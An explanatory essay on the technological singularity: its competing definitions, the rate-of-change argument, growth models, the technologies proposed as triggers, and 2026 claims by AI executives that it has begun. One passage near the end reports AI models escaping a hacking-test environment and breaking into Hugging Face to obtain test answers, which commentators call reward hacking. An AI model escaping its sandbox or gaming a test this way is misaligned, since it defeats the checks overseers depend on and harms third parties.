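# The technologies proposed as triggers of a singularity, and the argument from the rate of change

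## What a singularity is, and the argument from the rate of change

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or steer what follows. Most writers who expect a singularity think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. Some propose other technologies instead or as well: the enhancement of human minds, copies of brains run on computers, computer networks, and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. The idea usually comes with a claim that progress will keep accelerating until it changes human bodies, economies and governments faster than societies can adapt. People made that claim before anyone had built a capable AI system, and a person can accept it without thinking AI will be the cause.

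In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, for instance because it grows without limit. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, borrowed that image. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published writing on the subject. He wrote that year that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reprints the passage.

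### Three meanings

Vinge's idea of a singularity is about what people can know, but other writers use the word for a trend or a feedback loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, separated these three uses in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and gave a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

Technological change accelerates because existing technology helps people develop more of it. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago. People expect about as much change as they have lived through, so they expect too little. A stronger claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which would let forecasters predict when inventions will arrive. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, is the best-known advocate. According to the web forum LessWrong, he predicts the singularity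 will occur in 2045.

**A limit to prediction.** Human brains have produced all technological progress so far. Once something smarter takes over the work, the future differs in kind from the past. In the strong version of this argument, nobody can predict anything about that future without being as smart as whatever is producing it, just as you would have to play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. That seems too strong, because a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

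**An intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence can lead to further improvements in intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 for machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky also includes humans who use brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then produces superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost every kind of thinking) before it reaches physical limits.

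Interest in this last meaning has grown recently. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's definition as AI systems driving the improvement of AI, at a pace that rises until a few months bring what would otherwise have taken years. The definition does not require the result to be unpredictable.

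As Yudkowsky pointed out, the modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might predict the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong claim about the limit to prediction, because it predicts what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, because those minds would not keep to the old pace.

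### Why writers talk past one another

These three meanings are common, but Sandberg's 2010 paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine from the literature. Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on long-term risks.

| Meaning | What the word refers to | A proponent on Sandberg's list |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change | Ray Kurzweil |
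| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of new technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer suffices to predict the future | Vernor Vinge |
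| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthuman successors | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Jesuit philosopher |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Didier Sornette, physicist |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve; the moment when it stops speeding up | Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

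These are claims about different things, so evidence against one may not affect another, or may even support it. Evidence that technological growth is starting to level off would seriously weaken the case for accelerating change, but it is what someone who defines the singularity as the inflexion point would expect. A proof that infinite progress is physically impossible would refute only the meaning that almost nobody holds, yet Sandberg complains that people dismiss the whole subject on that ground. He adds that confusion also arises over whether the event would involve one small group or the whole world economy, and whether it would happen at the speed of computers or of historical eras.

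The term "singularity" is still used in different senses. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it means AI systems that reach the human level and then build systems that surpass it. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), it means the continuation of an acceleration that has run since the dawn of evolution. Under the first definition, the singularity has not begun unless machines already design superhuman machines, while under the second it could be said to have begun long ago.

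People rarely specify which sense they mean in public statements. Elon Musk declared in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Vinge used the black hole to represent ignorance of what lies ahead. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* instead interprets Musk's and Altman's remarks as claims that self-improving AI has passed a point of no return, which would need separate evidence from Vinge's claim.

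### John von Neumann on the speed of progress

People worried about acceleration before any of these definitions existed. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" by extrapolating from the doubling of coal extraction, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts. The use of the word "singularity" in this context goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found computing and game theory.

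The evidence for that is a single sentence in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary written by von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam after his death in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and so approaches no single one.

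Ulam's sentence offers little support for its status as a founding text. He paraphrases the conversation without dating it, and his wording leaves open whether he or von Neumann proposed the comparison. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer of 30 December 1957, Ulam (1957) described a first draft of the article as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for corrections. The sentence does not mention machines that outthink people. Vinge (1993) noticed this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress.

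Von Neumann's views on the speed of progress are easier to establish from his own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), published in *Fortune* two years before his death. He traced a coming crisis to the pace of progress and to a world too small and too badly organised to absorb it.

He argued that since the eighteenth century industry had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. People mostly used these gains to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times, habits and psychology set the pace of most activities. Faster technology therefore enlarged the political and economic units it affected. This expansion absorbed the tensions as long as there was new territory to use and states could integrate over wider areas. By the middle of the twentieth century, in his view, the units had grown nearly as large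 as the earth, and the room for further expansion was running out.

Von Neumann argued that existing states were too small for the technologies to come. In war, they would soon be as unstable as a country the size of Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even a minor nuclear invention might decide a conflict before the other side could devise a countermeasure. His other examples were abundant nuclear energy, automation, better communications and deliberate control of the climate. The essay describes computers as tools for calculation, planning and industrial control, and does not mention superhuman intelligence.

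He did not think prohibition would work, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate and only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban. The alternative was political adjustment, and he asked, "Can we produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed?" He was cautiously hopeful, because humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

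The essay's forecasts have a mixed record at best. Von Neumann suggested that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be intervening in the climate by then. Neither happened in the form he described. He had warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology turn out wrong, which applies to his own guesses too. His comparison between the speed of technological change and the speed at which people and their institutions can respond has held up better.

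### The argument in four premises

The current version of the argument rests on the same comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and with it a century's worth of challenges. If progress runs ten times faster and a legislature still needs five years to pass a law, the equivalent of fifty years of change at the old pace will have happened by the time the law passes.

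Written out in steps, the rate-of-change argument has four premises:

1. Some technology raises the speed of further invention.
2. The speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries.
3. Faster invention becomes faster change in bodies, economies and governance.
4. Adaptation does not speed up as much.

Therefore change outruns adaptation.

The argument works only if all four premises are true, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Premise 1 is false if the technology is useful for many things but not for research. For example, a brain implant that restores movement to a paralysed patient is valuable, but it may not speed up invention at all.

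Premise 2 can fail even when research tools improve a great deal. Suppose a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments as before, but each remaining discovery takes twenty times as many experiments. Discoveries then arrive at half the old rate. Sandberg considers an extreme case in which the number of useful facts is finite. Knowledge then grows exponentially at first and levels off as undiscovered facts become scarce.

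Invention can also outpace real-world change, in which case premise 3 fails. A chemist may find a promising molecule in an afternoon, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials, factories and doctors who are willing to prescribe it. An intelligence explosion would establish the first two premises without settling the third, because it could in principle happen inside a few data centres while little changed outside them.

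Premise 4 compares the speed of technological change with the speed of human adaptation. Von Neumann's point about human reaction times and habits supports it. But the technology that speeds up invention might also help people adapt, for example by helping them draft laws, detect harms or retrain workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes work on adaptation, such as making government institutions more responsive and more technically literate. If adaptation kept up, people could still steer very rapid change, though they would find it tiring.

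The conclusion also covers only half of the definition of a singularity. People fail to steer change that outruns adaptation, but they might still foresee it clearly. Showing that nobody could predict the future requires a further argument, usually Vinge's appeal to minds smarter than ours.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

How the speed-up in premise 2 behaves over time depends on the kind of growth it produces, and two kinds are easy to confuse. Exponential growth is defined by a constant doubling time. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, however large it has become.

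Now let the growth rate start at 3% and rise in proportion to the quantity. When the quantity has doubled, it grows at 6% a year, and when it has doubled again, at 12%. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 4.2. Each takes half as long as the one before, so the durations add up to a finite total of about 33 years, and into that span the formula fits infinitely many doublings. This is hyperbolic growth. With $x$ for the quantity, starting at 1, and $k = 0.03$, the two laws and their solutions are

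$$\dot{x} = kx,\quad x(t) = e^{kt} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot{x} = kx^2,\quad x(t) = \frac{1}{1-kt}.$$

The dot means the rate of change per year. The second solution divides by zero at $t = 1/k$, which is 33.3 years.

| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16.7 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 29.2 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 33.3 | 2.7 | no finite value |

The two curves nearly coincide at first. After five years the exponential quantity has grown by 16% and the hyperbolic one by 18%, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. An observer cannot reliably tell from a few years of fast growth whether it is exponential or hyperbolic.

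Although the formula reaches infinity at a critical date, modellers typically expect it to stop matching reality before then, because some limit that was negligible at the start comes to dominate. Exponential growth usually ends in a similar way, turning out to be the early part of an S-curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes a quantity will become infinite. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues also interpret the infinity in their own equations as the point where the model breaks down.

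A model that breaks down can still have been useful. Ord points out that a hyperbola might describe only a few years and still cover a rise of many orders of magnitude, because so much of the growth happens in so little time. Growth can also outpace every exponential without being hyperbolic. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity, doublings keep getting shorter, but their durations never add up to a finite total, so there is no date at which the quantity becomes infinite. The rate-of-change argument does not depend on such a date, because steady exponential change would be enough to outrun institutions that always adapt at the same pace.

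World population is a historical example of a quantity predicted to become infinite on a specific date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and their formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues observed a month before that date that the population was still finite, but the formula had stopped fitting decades earlier. Sandberg notes in his survey that population growth slowed and departed from the curve in the 1970s.

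## Which technologies the published accounts name

Writers most often name artificial intelligence (AI) as the trigger of a singularity. In a sample of ten influential texts from 1965 to 2026, eight explain how a singularity or an intelligence explosion would start, and all eight name AI. The second most common trigger is the enhancement of human minds, either by biological means or through brain-computer interfaces. Networks, brain emulation, nanotechnology and robotics are named noticeably less often. These figures are an original count from a hand-picked sample, not the results of a published survey, so they show what some of the best-known authors argued and do not measure opinion in general.

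A technology counts as a trigger here only if the author makes it a cause in the main argument. Many technologies in these texts would instead come after a singularity. Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes both kinds. Altman imagines that AI-driven research might deliver high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces within a year of some other breakthrough, which makes the interfaces a result. He also imagines robots that dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots and data centres. These robots count as a cause because they would themselves speed up progress.

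The oldest and narrowest account is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) is also mainly about machine intelligence. It treats brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, as one way to reach human-level AI, so emulation is a borderline case of a separate trigger. The most recent text, Clark (2026), *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, again names a single trigger. It draws examples from mathematics, biology and robotics, but stresses that AI underlies all of them.

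In 1993 Vinge listed four routes to a singularity: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. By the time of IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he had split the network route in two, making five scenarios, and expected some combination of them. In his Internet Scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In his Digital Gaia Scenario, the superhuman being is the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects.

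Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also lists five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, avoids the word "singularity" because people use it in too many senses, but he analyses an intelligence explosion at length. He thinks interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, and he expects better networks mostly to raise humanity's problem-solving ability gradually.

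Other writers start from a group of technologies rather than from intelligence. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he worried about self-replication in all three. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a molecular machine could make copies of itself. He wrote about dangers, such as an artificial plague or a robot species that displaces people. His whole row is borderline because a plague could kill millions without speeding up invention.

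*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) is a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, expected large gains in human ability from combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Human ability could improve greatly without the change getting out of control.

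Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) names the same three fields as Joy and describes them as overlapping revolutions that lead to the singularity. By "robotics" he mainly means machine intelligence at or above the human level, which he considers the most important of the three. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks summarised the views of Kurzweil and his colleagues for IEEE Spectrum, he also listed brain-computer interfaces and high-resolution brain scans followed by emulation. In Kurzweil's book, engineers use the scans largely to learn how to build AI, so emulation is again a borderline case.

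In the table, "yes" marks a clear cause and "(yes)" a borderline one.

| Account | AI | Brain-computer interfaces | Biological enhancement | Networks | Brain emulation | Nanotechnology | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | yes | | | | | | |
| Vinge, 1993 | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Joy, 2000 (borderline row) | (yes) | | (yes) | | | (yes) | (yes) |
| *Converging Technologies*, 2002 (borderline row) | | (yes) | (yes) | (yes) | | (yes) | |
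| Kurzweil, 2005 | yes | yes | yes | | (yes) | yes | (yes) |
| Vinge, 2008, in IEEE Spectrum | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Chalmers, 2010 | yes | | | | (yes) | | |
| Bostrom, 2014 | yes | (yes) | yes | (yes) | yes | | |
| Altman, 2025 | yes | | | | | | yes |
| Clark, 2026 | yes | | | | | | |
| Clear cases | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Borderline cases | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AI's lead depends much less on the choice of texts than the lower rankings do. Vinge appears twice in the sample. Without him, AI still has six clear cases out of six, but biological enhancement drops to two, interfaces to one and networks to none, because only he clearly names networks as a possible trigger.

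### Why artificial intelligence leads

Good argued that if a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, then the machine surpasses people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than itself, which could do the same again. Beyond the definition of the first machine, the argument's only claim about the world is that designing machines is intellectual work, which hardly anyone disputes. Good did not have to explain how the first machine would work or which field of science it would transform. He left open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build, and Premise 2 depends on both.

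Yudkowsky's example of people who use brain-computer interfaces to design better ones shows that the self-improvement loop does not strictly need an intelligent machine. But each round can take much longer with people than with software. If embryo selection produced a generation of exceptional scientists, they would need about 25 years to grow up and train before they could work on the next generation, so four rounds would take a century. An improved program can run on every suitable computer the day somebody finishes it.

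Clark seems to have had this contrast in mind when he opened his lecture. He gave as his credentials that he was human, that there was one of him, and that he had taken almost 40 years to gain the experience for the speech. If a program had that experience, its owner could copy it as often as the hardware allowed, and the copies might also think faster. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate about a million times that of the brain. But he thought an ultraintelligent machine would also need to do many things in parallel.

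Vinge cited the speed of software as a reason to expect a very abrupt transition. In a passage from his 2008 essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group trying variations of a general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Part of his evidence was the Slammer worm, malicious software that had spread across the internet very quickly. But Slammer only copied itself, without becoming any cleverer, so it is evidence of how quickly a finished program can spread but not of how quickly people or machines can write a better one.

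Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, raised a related objection in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that machines designing machines would never produce a runaway increase in intelligence, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not just from brain size or algorithms. Copying weakens this objection, because a copied program keeps what the original learned. The objection still partly applies to each new design, since a more capable system has to learn things that no earlier system knew, and some of that learning may have to wait for events in the world.

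AI also leads because other routes depend on the same computers. Vinge pointed out in 1993 that AI, networks and interfaces all depended on better hardware, and that only the biological route did not. Emulation depends on it too, because the copied brain has to run on a computer. By 2008 Vinge thought even biomedical enhancement would use computers indirectly, to analyse biological data.

This shared dependence weakens a common argument for expecting a singularity. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, called the breadth of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the strongest reasons for expecting one. Bostrom likewise argued that if one of his five paths is blocked, others remain. This reasoning works best when the paths can fail separately, and many of these cannot. Vinge had described a way for them to fail together. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants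 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If they were right, the computers of the day were as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge accepted that in that case people might never see a singularity. Hardware would improve until engineers could no longer automate the design of the next generation, and then level off.

Biology would have been the only path left, but by 2010 Vinge had dropped the biomedical scenario from his list and written that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". The technology investor Esther Dyson, however, told IEEE Spectrum that the singularity she was interested in would come from biology rather than machines. Her remark there is one sentence long and gives no mechanism.

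### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people usually imagine an AI project when they talk about superhuman intelligence, and that this was too narrow. He grouped interfaces and networks under the name intelligence amplification, meaning the use of tools to raise human mental ability. He thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

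His reason was that evolution had already done the hardest development work, so engineers improving a human mind could start from something that works, rather than first having to find out what a mind is in order to build one from nothing. He also thought amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. A person with a doctorate and a good computer, even one with no network connection, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

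Most of the projects he proposed were modest. They included chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, displays that would let people guide a program through a difficult mathematical search, and office networks that would make a group more effective than its members. Direct connections to the brain were harder. He thought 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works.

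Even that link would use only a channel the brain already has. Adding a new high-bandwidth channel seemed far harder to Vinge, and his best suggestion was to grow the interface together with the brain, starting with animal embryos. He could describe practical kinds of amplification that made people more productive, but the kind that might make them superhuman ran into problems he could not solve either.

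Neuroscientists interviewed by the science writer John Horgan for IEEE Spectrum described further obstacles to brain-computer interfaces. Surgeons have to insert electrodes through holes in the skull, which risks infection. Andrew Schwartz, who had helped monkeys control robotic arms with brain signals, told Horgan that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. Believers in the singularity responded that electrodes would be replaced by nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain and work on individual neurons, but these interfaces would then depend on advances in nanotechnology.

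Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, because people would take part in the change, but he could not persuade himself of it. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have evolved habits of deadly competition that a newly designed creature might lack. In his 2010 talk, Vinge saw the danger mainly in speed. He said an abrupt jump in human intelligence would not be especially safe, though a gradual one might be. When Joy asked Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, about Kurzweil's idea of people merging with robots, Hillis said the changes would come slowly and people would get used to them. If he is right, premise 4 is false for this trigger.

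People might not notice if the network route succeeded. Brooks suggested, half seriously, that some general intelligence might already exist on Google's servers. In 2007 he had asked Peter Norvig, then a senior scientist at Google, whether the company had seen unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Vinge agreed that a superhuman combination of people and databases would leave the most room to argue about whether a singularity had happened. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because everyday objects would behave so strangely.

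So far AI has made more dramatic progress than amplification, which counts against Vinge's 1993 guess. But he also predicted that advances in AI would be used in amplification, and much of the recent evidence could count as either. Clark reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years, and that a single person can write software that once took a team. Counting lines of code cannot show whether the researcher sets the goal and judges the result, as in the team of human and computer that Vinge described, or the system does most of the choosing, which would be closer to Good's machine.

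### Whether nanotechnology counts

Molecular nanotechnology is a clear trigger only in Kurzweil's row, partly because writers disagree about what counts as a singularity. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote in 1993, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Machines that could build anything from atoms would make people rich, but people would still decide what to build. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *technological singularity*, some other writers use the term for any radical change in society brought about by new technology, such as molecular nanotechnology.

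The disagreement is substantive. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose books popularised the field, described "assemblers", molecular machines that would make almost any product. Joy reports the claim that these products need cost no more than wood. If an assembler and each of its copies made one new copy a day, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days. Production would then change extremely fast, as premise 3 requires.

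Assemblers do not satisfy premise 1, because a billion copies of an assembler are no better at designing things than one. They would make more objects, but they would not increase the ability to invent, as Good's machine would. Cheap instruments and overnight prototypes would help researchers, perhaps a lot in some fields, but people would still have to think of what to build, at the speed they do now.

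That supports Vinge's position if a singularity requires a runaway in invention. But his phrase about a glut could also support the other side. Riches that society never properly absorbs might lie unused, in which case premise 3 fails. They might also spread faster than people could adjust their jobs and laws, even without a superhuman mind. Anyone who defines a singularity as change too fast to steer should count that second case as one, though Vinge would not.

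Joy feared a different scenario, known as grey goo, which he took from Drexler. Tough, artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This would happen too fast for anyone to steer, but it would end technological progress, because nobody would be left to invent anything. Calling it a singularity would stretch the word to cover any sudden catastrophe.

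Nanotechnology might also contribute indirectly, by supplying hardware for AI, which would still be the trigger. Treder (2008), in *Vinge's Singularity*, imagined nanofactories that put a supercomputer into a device the size of a grain of sand. A network of millions of these devices would provide ample hardware for a brute-force attempt at superintelligence. He added that this explained neither the software nor how intelligence arises in a living body. Joy described a nearer prospect in 2000. He expected circuits made of single molecules to keep computers improving for another thirty years, until they were a million times as powerful.

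### The declarations of 2026

For decades these arguments were about a future event. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the event was close or had begun. All of them were talking about AI, though they did not all mean the same thing.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that on 20 May, after Google's developer conference, Hassabis placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", close to it but not yet there. He compared current AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, to a dress rehearsal.

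Elon Musk went further, writing "We are in the Singularity" in a post on X that gave no definition or evidence. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* places the post a few weeks before Altman's remark, but the post that Shivam reproduces is dated 22 July, three days before the remark.

On 25 July, the podcast *Relentless* released an episode in which Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he called it the moment that he and others used to discuss at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and expected it to be hugely positive. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is a reasonable reading, although his quoted words do not say so. He had been more careful in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement"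 and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code completely autonomously. The essay describes people using AI to do AI research faster, whereas Good's loop requires the machine to do the designing.

In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said on a podcast that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at the human level in all areas, had effectively arrived. But The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up".

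The replies from researchers mostly concerned definitions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not think the threshold had been crossed and did not believe Altman thought so either. Shivam reports that Russell cited Altman's statement a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good reply to anyone who means an intelligence explosion, because if AI will do only part of the research two years from now, people are still driving the process today.

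Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, states that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is true under Good's and Vinge's definitions. The older definition, accelerating change, does equate the singularity with rapid progress that keeps getting faster, so his reply works only against people who meant something stronger by the word.

Bostrom, who was less dismissive, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but noted that they lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills as they work. The Week quotes him comparing the use of one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also thought people might be unable to tell when they are crossing into a singularity, just as someone falling into a large black hole would see nothing change at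 the event horizon.

If Bostrom is right about that, ordinary experience is poor evidence for either side. This is a problem for Altman and Musk, and also for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who gave the bluntest reply. Marcus pointed out that the age of abundance enthusiasts promised has not come, and that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired humans. These are sensible observations about premise 3, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside AI laboratories before its effects appeared in the economy.

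Marcus also complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant, and judging by the quoted evidence, he was right about Musk's post and Altman's podcast remark. His third point was that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and fail to do so mainly out of greed. But a society that could stop and never does is not controlling the technology very well. Shivam describes a statement by more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies, published the same month, which asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research began to outrun institutions. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a coordination failure in which no company will stop on its own. Under both Marcus's explanation and Gao's, AI development could be stopped, but nobody is stopping it.

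James Barrat, an author outside the companies who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman's remark and cited a recent security breach as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence interpreted the breach as reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score by means its designers did not intend. The models had kept to the objective they were given. An AI system can also escape human control without improving itself, and a break-in is not evidence that technology as a whole is changing faster.

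Clark gave the fullest statement of the claim on 17 October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok. Unlike Musk, he defined the singularity, describing it as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that humans struggle to keep up. He believed that 2026 had produced convincing evidence that it had begun. He noted that for half a century most countries had needed more and more researchers while the productivity of research fell. This is the obstacle in premise 2, and he argued that AI can now overcome it.

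Clark cited several examples as evidence. AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, often supplying the core insight. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find candidate drugs, some of which were already in trials. AI systems were also increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely. These examples support premise 1 because they show AI contributing to frontier research, but they do not yet show that discoveries in general are arriving faster. Clark himself expected science as a whole to accelerate in "the coming years". As a co-founder of Anthropic, he also has an interest in the answer, which he acknowledged by calling himself both a narrator of events in AI and a participant in them.

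Clark supported his claim by quoting a 1993 essay in which Vinge predicted that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. Vinge's condition is stricter than Clark's. In most of Clark's examples, people chose the problem and worked with the system on the answer. Vinge would probably have called this intelligence amplification and considered it a route to the singularity.

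## Theory of when faster research feeds on itself

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Each improvement makes further research more productive, but it also leaves discoveries that are usually harder to make. Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, published an equation that combines these effects in 1995. He meant it for technology in general, and most recent models of AI research adapt it.

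### The feedback equation

Let $A$ be the capability of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a given set of chips. Let $R$ be research input, meaning all the effort that goes into improving the software. Capability then grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The constant $\delta$ only sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the research input makes capability grow twice as fast if $\lambda = 1$, but only about 1.4 times as fast if $\lambda = 0.5$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast discoveries get harder. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling of capability halves the growth rate that the same research input can achieve.

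If people do all the research and their number stays constant, any $\beta$ above zero makes growth slow down. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. It rises as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

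The ratio $r$ is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With $r = 2$, one doubling of research input produces two doublings of capability, which supply two doublings of research input for the next round. With $r = 0.5$, one doubling of research input produces only half a doubling of capability, so each round supplies too little research input for the next to keep up the pace.

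Here is what happens with $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling that takes six months:

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| First ten doublings together | 1.65 years | 5 years | 512 years |
| All doublings together | 1.7 years | no finite total | no finite total |

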